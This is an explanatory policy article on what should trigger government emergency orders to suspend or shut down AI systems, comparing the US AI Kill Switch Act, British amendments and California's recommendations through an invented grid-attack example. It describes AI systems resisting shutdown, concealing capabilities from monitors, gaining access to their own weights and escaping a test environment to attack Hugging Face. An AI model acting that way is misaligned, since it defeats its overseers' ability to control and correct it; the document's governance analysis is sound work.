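# What Should Trigger a Government Emergency Order Against an AI System?

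## What is a trigger in an emergency law, and why write it in advance?

An emergency order against an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down that system, and it takes effect before a full hearing. Several legislatures are considering laws that would allow such orders. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). British MPs have proposed amendments with a similar aim. California's governor published recommendations in November 2026 that include a state shutdown power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,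 Anthropic releases*. In China, the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

Any emergency law needs a trigger, which is what must have happened, or what officials must suspect, before the government can issue an order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" when using one would be justified.

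The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability for their time. The UK government's 2024 definition, which *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) adopts, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The developer is the company that trains such a model and usually also runs it for customers. Training produces the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Customers of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI ordinarily don't receive the weights of its leading models. They send requests to servers that the developer controls, so an order to the developer can cut them all off at once. Developers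 and outside testers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack.

### Why governments want powers made for AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, argued for dedicated powers in its September 2025 report *Preparing for AI security incidents*. It objected mainly that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Britain relies heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which the think tank considers "imperfect and fragile". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might need to act within hours, but that under "20- or 50 year-old legislation" they might pull levers and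 find them "not really attached to anything".

His 34 proposals include powers to obtain information from AI companies, to direct what they do and to restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would rehearse for emergencies. Shaffer Shane does not expect governments to keep risky models off the market, and he asks how to prepare for "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". If he is right, the emergency power has to deal with risks that licensing or pre-release approval might otherwise have prevented, so its trigger matters more.

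The powers are fairly easy to list. Gevao summarizes them as powers for use during "a crisis" or "an acute incident", but a minister would need something more definite than either phrase to know whether the law allowed an order in a particular case.

### The parts of an emergency power

Suppose a parliament enacts this invented clause:

> If the Minister for Technology has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused the deaths of 50 or more people, the Minister may order the system's developer to suspend public access to it for up to 14 days. The High Court must review the order within seven days.

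The trigger is the condition about deaths. The Minister is the ordering authority and decides whether the facts meet the trigger. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is the evidentiary standard, which sets how sure the Minister must be. Early findings from investigators might be enough, whereas proof fit for a criminal trial would take months. The permitted measures are narrow, since the Minister can cut off public access but cannot make the developer delete the weights or close a data centre. The duration is 14 days. The court hearing is the later review, and it replaces the hearing the developer would normally get before an order.

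Suppose a company called Northlake sells access to a model called Heron. On 1 March an independent laboratory reports that Heron can attack the software that controls power grids, with no human help. On 9 March Northlake warns the Minister that an unidentified customer is using Heron to probe a regional grid. On 12 March power fails across a city and 31 people die. On 14 March investigators match the attack to Northlake's logs.

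The Minister can never act under the clause as enacted because the death toll stops at 31. The table below changes only the trigger.

| Wording of the trigger | When the Minister could first act |
|---|---|
| The system "has caused the deaths of 50 or more people" | Never |
| The system "has caused serious disruption to an essential service" | About 14 March, once the logs connect Heron to the blackout |
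| The system "poses a catastrophic risk to life or essential services" | Arguably 1 March, more comfortably 9 March |
| An independent evaluation "has found the system able to attack a power grid without human help" | 1 March |

The same 14-day suspension is useless under the first wording, responds to a disaster under the second, and might prevent one under the other two. The drawback of the last wording is that it would also permit an order against every rival model with the same test result, including models that grid operators use to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

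The trigger also affects how an order ends. If the law allowed renewals, a minister relying on a death count could cite the same deaths every fortnight to renew the order, since nothing Northlake did afterwards would change the count. A law with a harm-based trigger therefore needs a separate condition for lifting the order. A trigger that refers to a present danger is no longer met once Northlake has removed the danger.

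### Rules and standards, past and future, "may" and "must"

The death count in the invented clause is a precise rule because an outsider can check whether it has been reached. "Catastrophic risk" is an open standard, which leaves the ordering authority to judge whether a situation is bad enough. Computer Weekly used the phrase in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* to describe one of the British amendments. A rule is quicker to apply and easier to contest in court, but a standard can cover events that nobody imagined when drafting the law. Under a standard, however, two ministers with the same facts may reach opposite decisions, and a judge has little to measure either decision against.

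Rules are less exact than they look. If a patient in the blacked-out city dies when a ventilator loses power, somebody still has to decide whether Heron "caused" the death.

Triggers also differ in whether they respond to harm that has already happened or to the risk of future harm. Triggers for future harm can still include numbers. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model's release if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing $1 billion in damage, with a federal judge deciding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. These amounts are precise, but "posed a risk" is vague, because almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to more than 50 injuries. A trigger for future harm needs to state a probability as well as an amount of harm, or it will seem more exact than it is.

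Triggers also differ in what happens once they are met. A law that uses "may" leaves the ordering authority free to do nothing, as in Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain, under which regulations "may confer" shutdown powers on a minister. "Must" removes that freedom, and a trigger could even take effect automatically. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* blurs the line between "may" and "must". It says a government agency "shall" coordinate emergency containment "if appropriate", which leaves the agency most of the discretion that "shall" alone would remove.

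### The case for fixing triggers beforehand

The most obvious reason to write a trigger in advance is speed. Chatham House (2026), the London institute for international affairs, counts model shutdown protocols among the tools that a crisis response needs in real time, and these take time to build. It also recommends "off-the-shelf" legal arrangements, which officials negotiate or draft beforehand so that decision-makers do not have to start from scratch in a crisis. California, New York and the EU require incident reports, but reporting duties do not replace this preparation. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

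Events in June 2026 weaken the argument from speed and strengthen the others. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. No law contained a trigger for such an order. Commerce used export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Evidently, a government can move fast without a predefined trigger if it has a broad enough statute and the developer complies.

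It did so on weak legal ground. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a provision about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, but applied the order to all foreign nationals and did not explain which such uses the models enabled. It is also unsettled whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an "export". The essay concludes that the legal backing was "novel and uncertain". A plaintiff had sued by 23 June. If Anthropic had refused to comply, the government might have had to defend the order in court during the supposed emergency.

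Developers could not predict the order either. According to Rozenshtein, the government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. Without a published trigger, rival developers could not tell whether their own models would be next, and Anthropic had no agreed standard for what repair would end the suspension. Transformer, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, asked who gets to order such a shutdown and on what evidence. The government lifted the restriction after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, which argues that the shutdown had meanwhile hurt the people who defend networks against attack. With a written trigger, the two sides would still have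 disagreed about how serious the flaw was, but they could have argued, including in court, over whether it met the trigger rather than whether the government liked the company.

There were grounds for that suspicion. The administration had earlier tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Preventing misuse is perhaps the best reason to set the standard before anyone has a particular company in mind.

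*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this argument about older laws. Many US state emergency statutes, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down one such law during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days. Both changes came after governors had used the powers.

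For AI, Cato wants objective and verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A developer's internal warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. Declarations would lapse unless the legislature ratified them within a short period, such as 14 days. Cato answers the objection about speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours, but this holds only if the independent body can also report within hours.

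### The case against

A list of triggers covers only the emergencies that its drafters thought of. In the Heron example, parliament had a massacre in mind, so the minister had no power to act when a blackout caused 31 deaths. Something similar could easily happen with real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. A trigger based on the number of deaths would not cover that kind of intrusion, even if it were an alarming sign of what the same systems could do next. A detailed list can even leave a government worse off than having no list, if a court concludes that the legislature meant to exclude everything else.

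Definitions also go out of date. What counts as a "frontier model" changes as the technology advances, so a model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it gradually comes to cover ordinary products. California's legislators anticipated this. According to an official California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, the Department of Technology may advise on redefining which companies the law covers as the technology advances. The same law gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the governor's advisers now want to shorten that to 48 hours.

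These are good reasons to draft triggers broadly and revisit them often, but weaker reasons to have none. A government without a trigger will still act when it is frightened enough, as the US government did in June, and it will use whatever statute is available. A legislature worried about unforeseen cases can add an open standard to its list of triggers and make orders issued under that standard expire sooner. The open standard will, however, give developers less warning and courts less to enforce.

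### Five candidates

Five kinds of event or information could serve as the trigger for an emergency order:

- A dangerous-capability evaluation finds that a model can do something gravely harmful, whether or not anyone has used it that way.
- A serious incident occurs, meaning an event in which an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm above a level set by law.
- Control over a system is lost: it acts against its developer's or operator's instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, a class of emergency for which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, want response plans.
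- Someone steals a model's weights and can then run a copy beyond the developer's reach.
- An intelligence agency or a developer warns the government of a grave danger, perhaps on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

A serious incident is the only trigger that can justify an order solely on the basis of harm already done. A theft or a loss of control has also already happened, but it may not have hurt anyone yet, so the reason for an order is the harm that could follow. People often disagree about how much harm that is. The House of Lords Library, for example, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk.

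## What triggers do current bills contain?

Lawmakers have drafted two detailed shutdown powers, one in a US House of Representatives bill and the other in an amendment to a British cyber security bill. The amendment has a Commons version and a broader Lords version. The American trigger depends mainly on how an AI system has behaved, while the British trigger depends on whether an AI system helped cause a breach or failure of a computer network. The UK government has since proposed a different clause, and California's governor has published recommendations.

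### The AI Kill Switch Act: who could receive an order

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. The bill would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue emergency orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks and essential services. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto an order.

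The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to third parties through a hosted or similar service. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

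These conditions leave important gaps. A developer that uses a dangerous new model only inside the company appears to fall outside the bill until release, because it does not offer the model to third parties. A company in its first year of sales has no revenue from the year before. A developer that publishes its weights for free may earn nothing from the model, although an order to that developer could not recall the copies anyway. Because the bill uses the prevailing price of computing, a model could drop out of the definition as computing gets cheaper, without becoming less capable.

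The Secretary could close some of these gaps. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems by rule, considering what the systems can do and how developers make the weights available. This power does not cover the list of incidents that justify an order, so adding a trigger would take another act of Congress.

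### The four covered incidents

Lieu lists four kinds of "covered incident", any one of which is enough:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
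- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. An order based on interference with a shutdown instruction would not require any injury. The bill also does not specify who must have interfered, so an employee who blocked the instruction could apparently trigger an order, just as the system could.

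The item about deaths is ambiguous because the bill does not define "operator". Suppose a customer deliberately uses a model to attack a hospital and 12 people die. The developer did not intend the attack, so the incident seems to count. But if the customer is the model's "operator", the developer could argue that the incident does not count because an operator intended it. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would exclude most serious misuse, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about misuse by customers.

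Investigators can establish some kinds of concealment, such as a system deleting a log entry or disguising a network connection. Showing that it concealed an "intention" is much harder because they would first have to show that it had one.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. The system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights. The word "including" introduces the list, so other behavior can also qualify. Read literally, the definition would cover a customer-service system that started handing out refunds to improve its satisfaction scores. Any action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could not reasonably shut down a major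 model over refunds, but the incident would still meet the trigger.

### Tests do not count

Nothing that happens during "red-teaming" or "other structured testing" is a covered incident. Lieu defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but does not define "other structured testing."

The exclusion is partly justified. Testers deliberately provoke systems into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and developers would have good reason to test less if every successful test risked an emergency order. But the exclusion also means that no test result, however alarming, could support an order under this bill. This weakens the item on concealment in particular, because people are most likely to discover that a model has been hiding a capability during a test. Escapes from tests, such as the July intrusion into Hugging Face, would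 also lead to arguments about whether the incident took place inside the test.

### "Has occurred" and "credible risk"

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". If a system disabled its own monitoring, the Secretary could order a shutdown the same day, before anyone was hurt. But evidence that a system was likely to disable its monitoring the next day would not be enough.

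The bill also uses the phrase "credible risk" in a provision separate from the trigger, on the technical capability that companies must maintain. Under that provision, the Secretary would make a rule requiring each company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its capabilities, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident.

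A company might therefore have to build controls for responding to a credible risk, but the government could not order it to use them until the incident had happened. If the Secretary wrote a rule requiring companies to act on credible risks without an order, a company would have a good argument that the rule exceeded the Secretary's rule-making power, which covers only keeping the capability and reporting incidents.

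The bill requires the Secretary to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the rule on technical capability, but not when issuing an order. If a hospital network depended on a model, the Secretary would presumably consider that before ordering a shutdown, but it would be better for the bill to require it.

The bill also sets no evidentiary standard. The word "determines" doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be, so the courts would have to work out the standard under general administrative law.

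The reporting deadline is another weakness. A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it to the Secretary. The company will often be the first, and sometimes the only one, to know that its system has hidden something or resisted shutdown. The Secretary can investigate and subpoena documents, but those powers help only once someone suspects a problem. If an emergency power depends on past incidents, the government needs to hear about them within hours.

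### Orders, appeals and penalties under the American bill

An order could require any action that companies must be able to carry out, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would also have to preserve the model weights and technical records. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and makes a shutdown reversible. The company would have to tell users about the order where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

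A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, so this internal appeal ends within a week of the order. If the Secretary does nothing, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. Lieu's bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

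The order has no expiry date and, as with the invented death count, repairing the system would not undo the trigger. The company would have to argue that continued suspension was no longer proportionate, and after the first 48 hours the bill gives it no specific procedure for doing so, apart from going to court. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

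A company that defied an order could, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so that penalty would be ruinous. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty and keep a popular model running. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene even if the violation was only "about to occur".

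Under Lieu's bill, a company does not violate the law if it corrects a minor violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report, but it could seriously undermine emergency orders because the bill makes no exception for them. A company whose off switch failed when the government needed it could have a month to repair the switch without penalty.

Of the five candidate triggers, the bill would cover serious incidents and loss of control, but not test results. A person stealing a model's weights would not count as a covered incident, because the bill mentions access to weights only where the system itself obtains it. A warning from an intelligence agency or a developer could justify an order only as evidence that an incident had already happened.

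### Sobel's amendment in the House of Commons

The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates the rules that protect the computer systems behind services such as energy, water and healthcare. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), also known as NC12, would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State a power to shut down data centres or AI systems. Eleven MPs besides Sobel backed it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members.

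The Secretary of State could use the power in an "AI security or operational emergency". This exists when the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant network and information systems.
2. The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

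Sobel defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The definition sets no numerical thresholds.

The Secretary of State needs reasonable grounds for believing that there is a reasonable likelihood of one of these outcomes. A minister could meet that test while thinking that the disaster would probably not happen, which seems deliberate in a power meant for emergencies.

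The requirement of a compromise is much less flexible. The minister must believe that a breach or failure exists now, not just that one is coming, though that belief may turn out to be wrong. NC12 thus combines a present event with future harm. A minister could act after hackers had entered a power grid's control system and before they switched off the power, but not when an AI system had merely become capable of getting in.

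Misuse by people clearly counts, because the AI system can contribute to the compromise by "autonomous or non-autonomous means", whether it acted alone or a criminal directed it. This avoids the difficulty in the American bill about what an operator intended.

NC12 would amend a law about computer networks, so it covers only emergencies that involve them. Terrorists who used a chatbot to help make a pathogen might kill thousands of people without compromising any relevant system, and in that case the minister could not use the power. The American bill would at least permit an order after 10 deaths, if the Secretary could attribute them to the AI system's conduct.

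Supporters have also claimed more for NC12 than its wording supports. According to Computer Weekly, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said the amendment would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But the emergency must involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, which Sobel defines as a system available either to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A system still in training is available to neither. The amendment mentions superintelligence only as one subject of a report that the minister would have to give Parliament every six months.

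### A second trigger inside NC12

NC12 contains another, less noticed route to a shutdown. The regulations would require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, provide secure communication channels for the minister and take part in regular emergency exercises. Failure to comply would be an offence. The regulations could also let the Secretary of State take actions such as closing premises and turning off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, was committing it or "may be about to" commit it.

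The enforcement power is presumably meant to stop a data centre from disabling its shutdown equipment just before the government needs it. But as drafted, the power does not clearly require an emergency. A minister who suspected that an operator was about to miss a mandatory exercise could arguably turn off the operator's systems. If Parliament wants this power, it should limit its use to failures that would prevent an emergency order from working.

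Sobel divides oversight between Parliament and the courts. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State must give Parliament a report with reasons, and must try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel requirements and award compensation, which the American bill does not mention. But the explicit right to apply to the High Court covers only the enforcement powers just described. NC12 creates no special appeal against a shutdown order made in a catastrophic emergency, so a company would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

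NC12 also sets no maximum duration for an order, but it requires a review before a data centre reopens, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence. A company would therefore know roughly what it had to do to reopen.

The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official record of its stages. MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one of them, a requirement for a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The bill went to the Lords without NC12, and two peers tabled a revised version of the clause there.

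### The Lords version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, kept the three-part test and the definition of catastrophic risk. Their clause, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), changes who and what the power covers.

In NC12, the AI system that causes the compromise must be available to the public or essential services. In the Lords version, it may be any system "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". A model that a developer runs privately in a data centre would now qualify if it broke into somebody else's network. The minister still could not order that model's shutdown directly, because the power covers only data centres and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. The minister would have to close the whole data centre, which is odd when switching off one model would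 be enough.

The peers also added "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. Providers would share the duties that NC12 placed only on data centre operators, and breaches could lead to up to two years in prison.

The redrafting added a subsection on prison sentences and pushed the later subsections down by one, but the cross-references were mistakenly left unchanged. As printed on 21 August, the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court applies when ministers use powers under the subsection on sentences, which contains no such powers. Parliament could correct this in minutes, but it shows how easily careless drafting can make the safeguards in an emergency law fail, even when everyone agrees on them.

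Clement-Jones's clause, like NC12, requires that at least one relevant system has already been compromised. A minister could use it to stop a breach from spreading or getting worse, but not to prevent one. He described his proposal more broadly, as a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", according to BBC reporting quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

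Kidron proposed a separate clause that would apply earlier. It would require proof that certain AI products cannot cross a series of "red lines", such as evading shutdown, copying themselves in dangerous ways or substantially accelerating sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would have to approve each product before anyone in Britain could use it. The clause would create a licensing system but no emergency power, so a minister could not use it to switch off an approved model if the developer later discovered a dangerous capability.

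It was unclear whether the bill's category of digital services included chatbots, and UK Parliament lists another Kidron amendment whose stated purpose was to find out.

### Foreign systems and the limits of a national switch

A shutdown order in one country does not stop a system that runs in another. If an attacker used a model on servers in Virginia to break into a British water company, the Secretary of State could close every data centre in Britain without interrupting the attack. This is especially a problem for NC12 because it focuses on data centres. The Lords version could apply to foreign companies that offer their systems to British users, but a minister would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or equipment in Britain.

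Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, acknowledged in October that "much of the technology that will shape our economy" comes from abroad, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the Lords proposal but thinks it solves only half the problem, and he wants Britain to rely less on foreign providers. Civo would benefit from that shift, but Boost could still be right about the limits of a British order.

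The objection is a good reason to seek agreements with the United States, where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a model everywhere at once. It is a weaker reason to have no domestic power, because some systems run in British data centres, and blocking access from Britain could still help when the people misusing a model are in the country. An order should therefore require both that the trigger is met and that the minister believes the order would reduce the danger.

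### What the UK government chose instead

Ministers resisted AI-specific rules for much of 2026. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative frontbencher, proposed that incident reports state whether an incident involved new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems. According to TheyWorkForYou's transcript of the committee debate, *Clause 15* (2026), the minister refused because the bill was technology-agnostic. As of May, the government had not endorsed Sobel's plan either.

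*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A trigger worded this way would be far broader than those in the two shutdown amendments, because a system can pose a risk without having compromised anything.

On 12 October, Narayan promised government amendments to protect organizations from "loss-of-control" risks, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses and review them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", and that reporting duties might apply only to the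 victims of incidents and not to AI companies.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, and regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. The fullest description is by a critic, Smith (2026), who writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that officials could examine AI companies and their products largely as they saw fit, order developers to run their own tests, and sanction any that refused. A developer based anywhere in the world could fall under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

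On these accounts, the clause is mainly a power to investigate. Sanctions would apply when a company refuses to cooperate, whereas an emergency order responds to a danger, even if the company has done nothing wrong. An inspection might well uncover the evidence a minister would need for an emergency order, but the minister would need another law to make one. The regulations will probably determine what must happen before an inspection can begin.

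Smith worries that the clause will make developers slower to release their models in Britain. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little opportunity to examine it. That is a fair complaint about any broad power, and especially about this one, because ministers will fill in the details later.

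The government is less cautious about other technology suppliers. In August it proposed powers to direct essential services to add security measures, phase out a risky supplier's products or stop buying them. ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* quotes the cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, as saying this would let the government "act before a threat materializes". A government amendment in the 26 August edition of UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes the bill's power to give directions as applying in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests".

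So the same bill would let ministers give a water company orders about its suppliers on the basis of a risk, while the proposed AI shutdown power would require an actual compromise. Ministers might be able to use the supplier powers to make essential services stop using a dangerous AI model, but they designed those powers with hostile states in mind, and other customers could keep using the model.

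### California's recommendations

The California recommendations, as CalMatters described them, make a developer's refusal to contain a faulty system part of the trigger, so the developer gets the first chance to deal with the problem.

This condition has advantages. The developer understands its system better than any official does, and most companies would rather fix a dangerous fault than fight the state over it. The condition also makes false alarms less harmful, because a company can avoid an order by acting voluntarily. But a company may cooperate and still be unable to stop the system. It would not have refused to contain it, yet the state may urgently need to order a data centre or cloud provider to cut the power. A bill based on the recommendations should therefore also cover companies that try to contain a system and fail. It should also set a deadline after which delay counts as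 refusal.

### The texts compared

The differences matter a great deal in the Heron example. Its key events were the laboratory's finding on 1 March, Northlake's warning on 9 March about a customer probing the grid, the blackout that killed 31 people on 12 March, and the match with Northlake's logs on 14 March.

If Heron and Northlake met the size thresholds, the American bill would permit an order on about 14 March, once the Secretary could determine that the model's conduct had caused at least 10 deaths. Neither the laboratory's finding nor the warning would qualify as a trigger.

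Under either British shutdown amendment, the minister could act on 9 March and prevent the blackout if the customer had already broken into the grid's systems. If the customer had only been looking for a way in, the systems would not be compromised until 12 March. The minister could act that day, without waiting two more days for the logs, because the earlier warning would give reasonable grounds to believe that Heron was involved.

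California's approach would probably produce no order at all. Northlake reported the problem itself, and it would presumably agree to suspend the customer.

| Text | Trigger | Evidentiary standard | Before or after harm | Measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US), Lieu | Interference with shutdown; unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; concealment; loss of control | Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | After an incident, though only one of the four kinds requires harm | Suspending accounts, cutting off users, stopping or shutting down the system | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
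| NC12 (UK Commons), Sobel | Network compromise involving a deployed AI system and posing a catastrophic risk | Reasonable grounds to believe | After a compromise, before or after wider harm | Shutting down data centres or AI systems | Not in the bill that went to the Lords in June 2026 |
| Clement-Jones and Kidron clause (UK Lords) | As in NC12, but also covers privately run systems in data centres | Reasonable grounds to believe | As in NC12 | Shutting down data centres or widely deployed AI systems | Tabled by August 2026; the government put forward its own clause in October |
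| UK government amendment | Unclear from press accounts; sanctions follow non-compliance | Unclear from press accounts | Aims to learn from incidents and prevent repeats | Inspections, tests and sanctions | Tabled on 19 October 2026 |
| California recommendations | A system has gone wrong and the company refuses to contain it | None reported | After a failure, possibly before harm | State-ordered shutdown | Published in November 2026; would need legislation |

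## Should a dangerous-capability test result be enough?

A test result alone could not trigger an order under Lieu's bill or either of the British shutdown amendments. But tests often give the earliest warning of danger. In the Heron example, the laboratory reported its finding eleven days before the blackout, which would have given the minister time to prevent the blackout.

AI companies already tie some of their decisions to test results through frontier safety policies, which commit a developer in advance to particular precautions if a model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A legislature could use the same mechanism, but it would have to decide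 whether a result that justifies a company's precautions also justifies a government's emergency order.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold has four parts. The first is a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with an AI system and how. For example, a criminal who knows nothing about power engineering might use Heron to black out a city. The second is a test that imitates the difficult steps, such as an attack on a replica of a grid's control software. The third is the score that counts as crossing the threshold, such as three successes in ten attempts without human help. The fourth is a planned response, such as limiting Heron to grid operators whose identity Northlake has checked.

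A mistake in the threat model can make the rest of the assessment useless. If real attackers get into power grids by tricking employees into giving up their passwords, Heron could fail the test on control software and still help the attackers.

In the cheapest tests, developers ask a model questions about dangerous subjects, but a model that knows a lot about pathogens may still be of little help to someone in a laboratory. They also give models long tasks to complete by themselves. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model, which comes closest to measuring what the model adds to the danger.

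Zhang and colleagues credit the policy researcher Holden Karnofsky with the general form of these commitments: if a model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place. This form should appeal to legislators because people can agree on what to do if a dangerous model arrives even when they disagree about whether one is coming soon.

The same paper, which appeared in an earlier version in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, fits capability thresholds into Chinese emergency law. China divides emergency management into four phases, which are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In the prevention phase, a developer would set its thresholds and plan its precautions. In the monitoring phase, it would test its models regularly, and any model that crossed a threshold would trigger the planned precautions.

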